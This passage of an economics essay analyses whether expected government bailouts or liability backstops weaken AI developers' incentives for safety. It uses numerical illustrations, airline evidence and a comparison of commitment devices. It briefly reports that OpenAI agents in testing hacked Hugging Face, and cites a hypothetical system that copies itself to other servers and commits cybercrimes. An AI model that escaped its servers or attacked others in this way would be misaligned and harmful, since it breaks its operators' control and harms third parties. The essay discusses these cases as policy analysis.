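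Trout also points out that government charity can take forms other than bailing out an insolvent company, such as containing the damage, paying relief to victims, or offering loans and contracts on generous terms to help the industry recover. When the developer does not pay for these services, the public bears part of the cost of its accident.

Free emergency help weakens a developer's incentive to be careful most when the accident is small enough that the developer could have paid for the harm itself. In the illustration, the government could spend 200 billion on relief and still leave claims of 300 billion, three times what the firm owns. The firm would lose everything with or without the relief, so it would accept the same 1 percent chance of an accident. If the harm were only 80 billion, the firm could pay for all of it and would accept a 1.25 percent chance. If emergency services then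 absorbed half of that harm without charging the firm, its loss would fall to 40 billion and it would accept a 2.5 percent chance.

Trout concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could plainly pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Many start-ups could not. OpenAI might have to raise the money from investors, who could lose confidence and withdraw instead. OpenAI's value has grown a great deal since Trout's analysis, to about $852 billion if the reported price of the government's proposed stake is right. But much of that value depends on hopes of future profit, and a disaster could destroy it before victims received anything.

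The owners would still lose that value, even if their victims could not collect it. In the illustration, owners with 852 billion to lose would be more careful than society needs them to be. So a rescue that saved the company and let its owners keep it would weaken their incentive to be careful more than one that paid the victims and left the owners with nothing.

Governments sometimes charge for their protection, or try to, but a charge reduces charity hazard only if it rises with the risk. Trout notes that the American programme that backs insurers against terrorism charges essentially flat rates, and cites evidence that it creates more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other rich countries. Concern about charity hazard also led the United States to phase out the government's indemnity for nuclear accidents and make reactor owners share more of the risk among themselves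 instead.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) nevertheless recommends the nuclear system as a model for AI, with private insurers bearing the first losses, the industry the next, and the government the rest. In return, the government could demand premiums, better security and more openness. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends that Congress prepare a similar layered backstop. These proposals would replace an uncertain expectation of free help with an explicit promise. That could make a developer more careful if it already expects free help, but less careful if it expects none and its premium does not depend on its behaviour.

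### Backlash instead of a bailout

A disaster might turn the government against the industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American reactor owners faced stricter regulation and slower growth. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout observes that a regulatory backlash and a bailout are to some extent mutually exclusive, so anyone who expects an AI disaster to cause a backlash has less reason to worry about charity hazard.

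Suppose the firm in the illustration sees an even chance of a bailout and a backlash. It would lose 50 billion in a bailout. A backlash would cost it 150 billion, made up of its 100 billion in assets and 50 billion in profit it would otherwise have earned. The average loss is 100 billion, so the firm accepts the same 1 percent risk as a firm that expects neither. If it put the chance of a bailout at 75 percent, its average loss would fall to 75 billion and it would accept a risk of about 1.3 percent.

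The government could do both, much as it protected bank depositors but removed the banks' managers in March 2023. Trout's "to an extent" allows for this. After an AI disaster, the government might keep the developer's services running, compensate the victims, and restrict what the developer and its rivals could build next. The developer's lenders might then be protected while its owners lost a great deal.

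The threat of a backlash gives each AI developer less reason to prevent an accident than the industry as a whole has, because the careless developer would bear only part of the harm. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies discovered that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout quotes. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out, and other reactor owners pressed them to settle. An accident at a careless AI developer could similarly lead to strict rules for rivals that had done nothing wrong.

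### Cheaper capital and faster growth

A backstop for crashes may still affect safety indirectly by making loans cheaper. A developer can then buy more chips and build more powerful systems sooner, and safety work may fall behind.

Friar's remark described the first half of this chain. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she supported a guarantee so that AI companies could keep up their spending. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* (Bort, 2025) reports that OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres and computing, with revenue running at $20 billion a year.

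OpenAI had also asked for help that would lower its costs without a rescue. On 27 October 2025, it asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*, 2025). It also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for makers of electrical equipment such as transformers. Such subsidies speed up construction even if everyone is certain that the government would let OpenAI fail.

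Some of AI's lenders may already have a backstop. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private credit firms, which lend outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. Many of their parent companies also own life insurers, which hold some of the riskier loans. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders' claims. Lenders with this protection could finance AI at lower rates than the risk justifies, even if Congress has promised the developers nothing.

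Faster growth does not automatically make an accident more likely, because a developer with more money can also spend more on safety. Three changes to the illustration show what matters, each for a firm that would lose its 100 billion of assets:

- **The system becomes twice as dangerous before any safety spending.** The firm spends another 0.7 billion and brings the accident chance back to 1 percent.
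- **Haste makes each dollar of safety spending half as effective.** The firm spends 3.2 billion instead of 2.3 billion, and the accident chance still rises to 2 percent.
- **A disaster would do 1,000 billion of harm instead of 500 billion.** The firm spends nothing extra, because it can lose only what it owns. Expected harm doubles to 10 billion.

The indirect path is therefore most dangerous when developers can buy computing power faster than they can buy safety, or when more powerful systems can do more harm than their developers could ever pay for. Both conditions are plausible for AI. Testing takes time, and more funding may not quickly produce some of the research that safety requires.

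Competition makes it harder for developers to take time for testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, notes that companies risk losing customers to less cautious rivals if they delay a release to do more testing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study, predicts that market pressure will quickly reduce developers' investment in tests for new dangers. Cheap capital for everyone could intensify the race, since all developers could grow faster without gaining any time for testing.

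### Developers short of money

Cheap capital could also improve safety, because a company that is running out of money may save on precautions. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this idea on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose modelled the number of accidents that an airline should expect in a year as

$$\text{expected accidents}=\text{departures}\times e^{\,\beta m+\dots}$$

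where *m* is the airline's operating margin in the previous year, or its profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue, and β is the effect to estimate. The dots stand for other influences on risk, such as the length of flights, the airline's experience, and flying in Alaska. Using the previous year's margin prevents the cost of an accident from making it look as though low profits had caused it.

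Rose estimated β at about −0.97, which means that an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate fell just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which makes it unlikely that good management alone explains the result by making airlines both profitable and safe.

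The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data were too sparse to prove that size mattered, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 showed the same difference much more clearly. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely.

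However, a later study of 133 American airlines by Madsen found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, the university where the study was done. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Perhaps managers economise on safety when a target is just within reach. On this evidence, giving a struggling company money could make it either safer or less safe, depending on how close it was to its goal.

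How careful an AI developer is may depend as much on how it expects to fail as on how close it is to failing. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can be ruined either by poor profits or by claims after an accident. The firm may take even more care than is best for society if claims are the greater threat. But if poor profits are the greater threat, spending on safety brings ruin closer, and the firm takes less care than its limited assets alone would explain. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are more threatened by poor profits, since they lose money quickly and fear falling behind their rivals more than a rare disaster.

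A crash-triggered backstop could therefore improve safety. Suppose each billion the firm in the illustration spends on safety also raises its chance of running out of money by one percentage point, and running out would cost it 100 billion. Each billion of safety spending then carries an additional expected cost of 1 billion, so safety effectively costs the firm twice as much, and it accepts a 2 percent chance of an accident instead of 1 percent. If the government promised to cover the firm's losses if it ran out of money, but not if it caused an accident, the chance would return to 1 percent. The benefit would last only if the firm did not use its new security to borrow more and grow until it was short of money again.

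### Customers who want safe models

Developers also lose business when their systems make mistakes. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The AI company first chooses how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each agency over the price. The agencies decide how much more safety training to pay for, and they compete for customers. Accidents, which damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines, become rarer as the model trains on more safety data.

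Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so some of its gain is their loss. The AI company may spend too little. Suppose it could spend $10 million on training that would save its customers $16 million. If bargaining let it keep only half of the saving, it would receive $8 million, so it would not do the training. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard raises spending, although a very strict one may slow the use of AI or drive the AI company out of the market.

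A government backstop would hardly affect these incentives, because no government compensates a company for customers who leave after a chatbot gives bad advice. But the model excludes catastrophic risks, and customers have less reason to worry about harm to others. In December 2025 Trout gave the example of a system still in testing that copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were also still in testing, so they were not a product customers could refuse to buy, and the victim was another company.

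Tsoy's findings are therefore consistent with the gloomier view in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warns that firms in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when starting costs are high, serving another customer is cheap, and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Customers can make developers careful about errors that hurt customers, but care about rare disasters that hurt strangers depends more on liability, regulation and developers' own concern. Of these, an expected bailout mainly weakens liability.

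### Founders who care about the outcome

Altman told Axios in September 2026 that "no one intellectually honest" could look at what was happening without feeling the weight of responsibility. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Axios, 2026) reports that he expected companies like his to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up with their models. OpenAI was then under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach, so his concern about the outcome is hard to separate from his concern for the company.

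Even partial concern for others reduces the effect of a backstop. Suppose the founder in the illustration counts each dollar others lose as a ten-cent personal loss. Without a backstop, the founder accepts about a 0.7 percent chance of an accident. If the government covers half the firm's loss, that chance rises to about 1.05 percent instead of doubling. A founder who cared about everyone's losses equally would accept a 0.2 percent chance with or without a backstop, because the backstop would only change who paid.

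Trout doubts that money is the main influence on these founders. Trout expects that Altman or Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and therefore argues that the companies' limited ability to pay is not their most important source of carelessness. This reasoning also weakens the case for worrying about charity hazard, because if having another $20 billion at stake would not make a founder much more careful, expecting the government to cover $20 billion should not make the founder much less careful.

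Concern about the future can also push a founder to hurry. Someone who believes that the first company to build extremely capable AI will decide humanity's future may think it irresponsible to let a rival win. Trout adds that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. In the illustration, a founder who thought the danger was a tenth of its true size would already spend nothing on safety, so a backstop could not make that founder less careful. The true chance of an accident would be 10 percent.

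### A harm that nobody survives

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. No insurer or government could pay anyone afterwards, so even a selfish founder who takes the danger seriously has the same reason to prevent it with or without a backstop.

A backstop could still make extinction more likely, because the precautions that prevent lesser disasters may also prevent the worst one. Trout expects the two risks to be linked in this way. Suppose that one accident in ten would kill everyone, and that the firm's owners would give up 1,000 billion dollars to avoid such an accident and would lose 100 billion in any other. Their average loss per accident is then 190 billion, and they accept an accident chance of 0.53 percent. If the government would cover half of their loss in the other accidents, their average loss falls to 145 billion and they accept a chance of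 0.69 percent. The chance of extinction rises from about 0.053 to 0.069 percent, even though the backstop would pay nothing after an extinction.

Better security or more reliable control of AI agents might reduce the risk of both ordinary accidents and extinction, but cheaper precautions that only limit the cost of ordinary accidents would not change the risk of extinction.

### The missing measurements

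No study appears to have measured whether expecting a backstop makes AI developers less careful. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". The closest evidence comes from other industries. German banks got into distress more often when they expected a rescue, but that finding concerns financial risk. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they own too little to pay for the harm. Those studies are closer to the case of a backstop triggered by an accident, but they don't involve a government rescue.

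To measure the effect in AI, researchers would first need to know how careful each developer is. They could compare how much developers spend on safety, how many staff and how much computing power they devote to it, and how long they test each model before release. Much of this information is private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies share little about how they manage risks and that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge whether their precautions work. New rules in California and the European Union call for reports of serious incidents, which may help if companies use the same definitions.

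Researchers would also need to know what support the developers expect. Bond yields and the price of insurance against default could reveal what support lenders expect in a crash, as they do for banks. The terms of liability insurance or companies' internal documents would be more useful for studying expectations about accidents.

Researchers would need an event that changed developers' expectations of a backstop without changing the technology. Sacks's refusal of a bailout in November 2025 mainly concerned crashes, while Bessent's refusal of a "liability shield" in September 2026 concerned accidents. Researchers could check whether, after each statement, developers that had hoped for help tested their models for longer than developers too small to expect any. The comparison would be difficult for Bessent's statement, because the Hugging Face breach two months earlier had given all developers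 another reason to be careful.

Disasters are too rare for their frequency to show whether developers have become less careful. If five developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year, there would be one every twenty years on average, and at 2 percent, one every ten. Rose had data on 35 airlines, which averaged more than one accident a year each, and still could not establish from accidents alone whether profits mattered more to safety at small airlines than at large ones. Researchers studying AI would have to rely on near misses, as Rose did in part. They would face the same reporting problem, because a careful company that reports every near miss can look more dangerous than a careless one that reports few.

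## Commitment devices for AI companies

On 28 October 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, unveiled a resolution against bailing out AI companies. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or less attractive, and a resolution is a weak one. Governments could try stronger devices, such as a legal ban or compulsory insurance. To reduce safety risk, a device has to affect the people who decide how much care to take, and officials have to still want to keep to it after an accident. It should also hold when several developers are in trouble at once, since that is when a rescue is most tempting.

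### The House resolution

The text Casar submitted would put the House on record against "any measure to rescue insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms". It lists the tools officials might use, including the Federal Reserve's emergency lending under section 13(3), direct injections of capital, debt guarantees and the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury used to guarantee money market funds in 2008. Financial firms that lost money on AI would get no rescue either. Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy. Executives who took excessive risks or broke the law would have to return their gains and everything they bought with those gains, including yachts and "survival bunkers".

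The House resolution would not bind anyone, and it would leave the laws on bankruptcy and federal assistance unchanged, as Luckey (2026) explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*. It also expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, says they want lawmakers on the record before a crisis because officials could respond to one without a vote of Congress. But the resolution could not restrain those officials. Emergency lending needs approval only from the Fed's board and the Treasury Secretary, and use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund needs approval only from the Treasury Secretary and the President.

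The resolution might embarrass lawmakers who signed it and later voted for a rescue. Waters is likely to chair the House Financial Services Committee, so her signature makes a rescue bill less likely to pass. Still, only 13 members sponsored the resolution. If their embarrassment added 5 billion dollars to the cost of a rescue in the base example, the rescue would cost 45 billion, still less than the 100 billion cost of a failure.

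The sponsors had a market crash in mind. "Any measure" would also cover rescuing a developer that faced ruinous claims after an accident, but the sponsors do not discuss that case.

The sponsors' plans for helping everyone else may do more to make a refusal credible. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists unemployment insurance, housing assistance and spending that starts automatically in a downturn. If such help reduced the cost of a failure in the base example from 100 billion to less than 40 billion, the government would prefer to let the firm fail. But the sponsors also want to protect pension funds. If those funds have lent to AI companies, covering their losses would restore part of the guarantee the sponsors want to rule out.

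### A binding ban

Congress could instead pass a law against rescuing AI companies. Manríquez thinks the Democrats' victory in the November elections makes binding limits on the Fed and the Exchange Stabilization Fund a real possibility. A law is harder to abandon than a resolution because repealing it requires both chambers and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. But passing a law has the same requirements, and President Trump might not sign it.

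Congress would also have to decide whom the ban covered. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer opposes any AI bailout and counts chip makers, cloud companies, data-centre builders and lenders as part of the AI industry. If the ban covered only the companies that develop models, the government could still rescue their lenders, and that possibility is enough to encourage risk. If it covered every financial firm with money in AI, it might stop the Fed from helping large banks in a panic, and Congress would then probably repeal it within days.

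Like the ban on rescuing single banks, a ban on rescuing AI companies would change the decision in the base example only if it added more than 60 billion dollars to the cost of a rescue. After a major accident, refusing a rescue could cost far more than in that example. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from disaster victims or to let a critical industry collapse. Owners and lenders who agree with Trout would ignore the ban.

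### Keeping developers replaceable

A government can refuse a rescue more easily if the failure would do little damage. Sacks relied on this when he said that other companies would take a failed developer's place. He counted at least five leading developers, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies provide the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. Many customers would have to switch at once if one of the three failed.

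Regulators could make switching easier by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to keep a second AI supplier ready, or by making developers deposit a working copy of each model with an outside custodian. They could also limit how much developers and their suppliers invest in one another, so that one firm's failure would not weaken the firms that might replace it.

If one developer caused an accident and its rivals were healthy, officials would have no reason to save it, and its owners would know this beforehand. The device fails if the accident reveals a flaw that all advanced models share, because regulators might have to shut down the rivals' models too. It also fails in a general crash, when no rival can afford to expand.

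Having more developers may itself increase safety risk. Trout warns of the "unilateralist's curse", a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. The more people who can each take a harmful step on their own, the more likely it is that one of them will take it by mistake, even if all of them mean well. If each developer has an independent 1 percent chance per year of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 2 percent with two developers and about 4.9 percent with five.

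### Saving the service but not the owners

A government could announce that it will keep an essential AI service running, but that the developer's owners will lose their shares and its executives their jobs. American bankruptcy law already allows part of this because, as Luckey notes, a company can keep operating while it restructures its debts under Chapter 11. But a developer that spends more than it earns would need new money throughout the process, and the government might have to provide it. A special law could set out in advance who would take charge, which services would continue and who would bear the losses.

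Officials would have little reason to spare the owners after an accident, since the service can continue without them. Dismissing executives is harder. Almost all OpenAI employees threatened to leave when its board dismissed Altman in 2023, and the White House worked to bring back Nvidia's chief executive when share prices fell in November 2026. A government might keep the executives who caused an accident for fear that nobody else could run the company.

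The executives who made the mistake may also have left by the time of the accident. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, on how hard it is to hold managers who stay only a few years accountable for rare accidents. Making executives return their gains would help. Luckey points out that criminal prosecution would require evidence that they had broken the law. It would be simpler to hold back their bonuses for ten years and cancel them if a system they approved caused a disaster. The prospect of losing control of the company may be a stronger deterrent for founders who care less about money.

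Lenders can also have a reason to care about safety, but those who hold collateral usually don't, because they collect before accident victims do. Suppose the developer in the earlier safety-spending illustration, which has 100 billion dollars of assets, has borrowed 60 billion against its chips and data centres. A disaster would cost the owners only the other 40 billion, so they would accept a 2.5 percent chance of an accident. If the law put victims ahead of lenders, the lenders would have 60 billion at stake. If they could also judge the developer's risk and charge more interest for a higher one, the owners would accept only a 1 percent chance.

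In a general crash, keeping several services running might take a lot of public money. The government could still wipe out the owners' stakes in each company, so companies would gain less by failing together than they would under an ordinary bailout.

### Rewarding a good safety record

A government that expects to support AI companies in a crash could promise more to those with better safety records, much as Philippon and Wang propose favouring stronger banks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crash each year, and the government would give the safer of two developers 30 billion dollars and the other 10 billion. Being the safer developer is worth an average of 2 billion dollars a year. The government spends 40 billion however it divides the money, so it has no reason to break the promise unless the less safe developer would be hard to replace.

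If an accident caused the crash, public anger at the developer responsible would make the promise easier to keep. But the scheme gives no incentive to a developer that expects to fail alone, or that has enough money to survive a crash without help.

The main difficulty is judging which developers are safer. If the government counted reported incidents, developers would hide their near misses. It could use outside inspections completed before the crash, but a developer competing for 20 billion dollars would have a strong reason to prepare its systems for the inspection rather than make them safer in use.

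### Liability for developers

Members of Congress have proposed making AI developers pay for more of the harm they cause. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

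Courts decide these claims, so a minister who wanted to spare a developer could not simply cancel them. Congress could still limit claims after an accident, but victims would fight to keep their right to compensation. The main weakness is that a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two ways to deal with this. The first, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil supports, is to award punitive damages (damages beyond the harm done) when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm, the developer could pay only $100 billion of it, and ten such accidents happen for every catastrophe. Adding $40 billion to the damages for each accident would make up the $400 billion the developer could not pay. Courts would have to judge how close each accident came to catastrophe, which could be very difficult.

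The other option is to make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible developer cannot. Each company would then have a reason to watch its rivals. But if there were five developers with 100 billion each, a 500 billion disaster would ruin them all, and the government would face the joint failure it most wants to avoid. The industry's share therefore needs a limit low enough for the other developers to survive paying it.

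### A backstop with a price

A government could promise to pay for the worst accidents and charge developers for this insurance, instead of promising to refuse a rescue. It would collect money before a disaster and would not have to break its word afterwards. Whether developers became more careful would depend on the fee.

In the safety-spending illustration, suppose the government promises to pay all 500 billion dollars of claims after a disaster and lets the developer keep its assets. Each additional percentage point of annual accident risk then costs the government 5 billion dollars a year on average.

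| Government's policy | Added yearly fee per percentage point of risk | Accident chance the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop with a flat fee | nothing | 10% |
| Backstop with a partly risk-based fee | $1 billion | 1% |
| Backstop with a fully risk-based fee | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| No backstop | no fee | 1% |

With a flat fee, the developer has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. With a fully risk-based fee, it chooses the level of safety that is best for society, even though it would lose nothing in a disaster. A fee that reflects less than a fifth of the added risk makes the developer less careful than it would be without a backstop.

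### Nuclear power and terrorism

When the United States began to license commercial nuclear reactors, electricity companies largely refused to build them without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor owners buy private insurance and promised government cover for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, private insurers now cover about the first $500 million of losses from an accident, reactor owners together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for any losses beyond that.

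Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies without charging for it. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The government responded with a programme that shares insurers' losses from future attacks.

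According to Trout, private companies took on more of the risk under both programmes because they knew where their responsibility ended. But the government charged nearly flat rates in both, and it collects payment for terrorism cover only after an attack. The table suggests that this gives companies little reason to be careful unless private insurers provide one.

Insurers have monitored and priced risk in nuclear power to some extent. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, inspects reactors and charges more for those it considers riskier. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. However, insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island,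 and the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much larger than it was in 1957.

The Three Mile Island accident led reactor owners to set up a safety institute and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A reactor owner has to join the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. The institute once passed damaging information to the regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives at a company that owned a nuclear plant. Since 1975 the law had required reactor owners to share each other's largest losses, but they would pay only after an accident. Trout points out that the owners created an effective safety body only after they had suffered a major accident and begun to pay premiums in advance.

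### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Trout proposes requiring the few companies building the most advanced AI to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers could not exclude these catastrophes from the policy. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because such an insurer would be unlikely to challenge its owner.

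Trout thinks a broader mandate would be less effective. If many AI businesses each had to buy about $100 million of cover, insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims. With only a few customers and billions at stake, an insurer would have to study in advance how each developer might cause a catastrophe.

Insurers might refuse to sell such large policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6 to 10 percent of the cover for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and probably not to offer policies much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a pool if no mutual formed. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to them.

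Even $2 billion is only 0.4 percent of the harm in the illustration, so the policy would leave open who pays for most of a disaster. Its main benefit would come from inspections and conditions, such as requiring better security before covering a developer. However, the threat to refuse cover has its own time inconsistency problem, because under the mandate a refusal could force a leading developer to stop work, and officials might press the insurer to relent. They would be less likely to do so if other developers could take over that developer's customers.

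Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price each developer's risk, because insurers have had difficulties with insurance against cyberattacks. Trout accepts that this would be hard but replies that insurers can still demand particular precautions and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. The higher charges would discourage developers from deploying AI too widely, but a fee based only on scale would not reward a developer for making its systems safer.

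Insurers might also lobby to reduce developers' liability. However, Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers influencing the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. A single insurer for all developers could also save money by keeping safety standards low, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it followed normal practice.

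Another objection is that private inspectors might give the government less reason to develop its own expertise. Trout considers this a reasonable concern, but argues that private oversight can work alongside public regulation and is often more effective when companies fear stricter rules. Trout and several contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work for insurers, so both sources may be too optimistic about what insurers can do.

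Scherer argues that the government does not need to protect the AI industry, because AI is not vital to the economy and its collapse would not spread as a banking crisis does. If so, an explicit backstop would create an unnecessary guarantee. But Scherer is discussing a market crash, and an AI accident could harm many people even if the industry were not vital to the economy.

Officials would also be tempted to set the government's fee too low. They would have to charge developers more every year, while any benefit might come long after they left office. The American government has had this trouble with flood insurance, so charging for a backstop does not entirely solve the problem that Kydland and Prescott illustrated with a flood plain.

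The shared part of the cover could fail if an accident caused a crash, because the other developers might be unable to pay. Collecting their contributions in advance and investing them outside the AI industry would reduce this risk. An accident policy would not protect developers or their lenders from an ordinary crash, so it would not change expectations of a bailout after one.

### When the government owns shares

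The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts direct investments in AI companies as part of the government's existing support for the industry. A larger holding, such as the stake in OpenAI under discussion in 2026, could give the government a financial reason to rescue a company it would otherwise let fail.

Suppose a developer is fairly easy to replace, so its failure would cost society 30 billion dollars, while a rescue would cost 40 billion. The government would let it fail. Now suppose the government owns 30 percent of the developer, and all the developer's shares together would be worth 50 billion after a rescue that spared the owners. If officials count the 15 billion they would save on the public's shares, the rescue seems to cost 25 billion, so they go ahead with it. In this example, the decision changes only if the government owns more than 20 percent. If the government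 owned shares in several developers, a joint failure would threaten all of those holdings.

Government ownership can also weaken regulation before an accident. If delaying an unsafe model would cost shareholders 20 billion dollars, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose 1 billion by ordering the delay.

In return, the government might get a seat on the board, access to test results or a veto over the release of dangerous models. These powers could affect safety decisions before anyone was hurt, if the government had staff who could judge the evidence. An ordinary 5 percent holding would bring few votes. A "golden share", which carries special voting rights but little or no claim on profits, could provide a veto without giving the government a reason to protect the share price. Officials could still use the veto for political purposes.

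### How the devices compare

The table ranks the devices from most to least promising. The order is a judgment, since nobody has tested any of them on AI developers.

| Device | Would officials keep to it after an accident? | Does it reach the people who decide on safety? | Does it hold if several developers are in trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the service but not the owners | Probably, though they may keep the executives | Yes | Partly, at a high public cost |
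| Compulsory insurance with a priced backstop | Yes, within the agreed limits | Yes, if inspections and fees reflect risk | Partly, if developers have paid in advance |
| More support for a better safety record | Probably, if the worst developer is replaceable | Yes, if the record is hard to fake | Yes |
| Liability | Probably, though Congress could cap claims | Partly, up to what the developer owns | Poorly |
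| Keeping developers replaceable | Yes, if rivals remain healthy | Partly, through the owners' losses | No |
| Binding ban | Probably not in a catastrophe | Only if they believe it | No |
| Government shareholding | No, it adds a reason to rescue | Only if it brings real control | No |
| House resolution | No | Hardly | No |

A promise to rescue an AI company's service but not its owners ranks first among these devices, because officials can keep it without letting the service collapse. Compulsory insurance is more likely to prevent an accident, but it works only if someone can measure the risk and is willing to charge for it. A government could combine the two, and both would work better if developers were easier to replace.

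Compensation and penalties afterwards are useless for an accident that might kill everyone. The inspections that come with insurance or a veto over dangerous releases could still help, because they can stop a developer before it causes harm.
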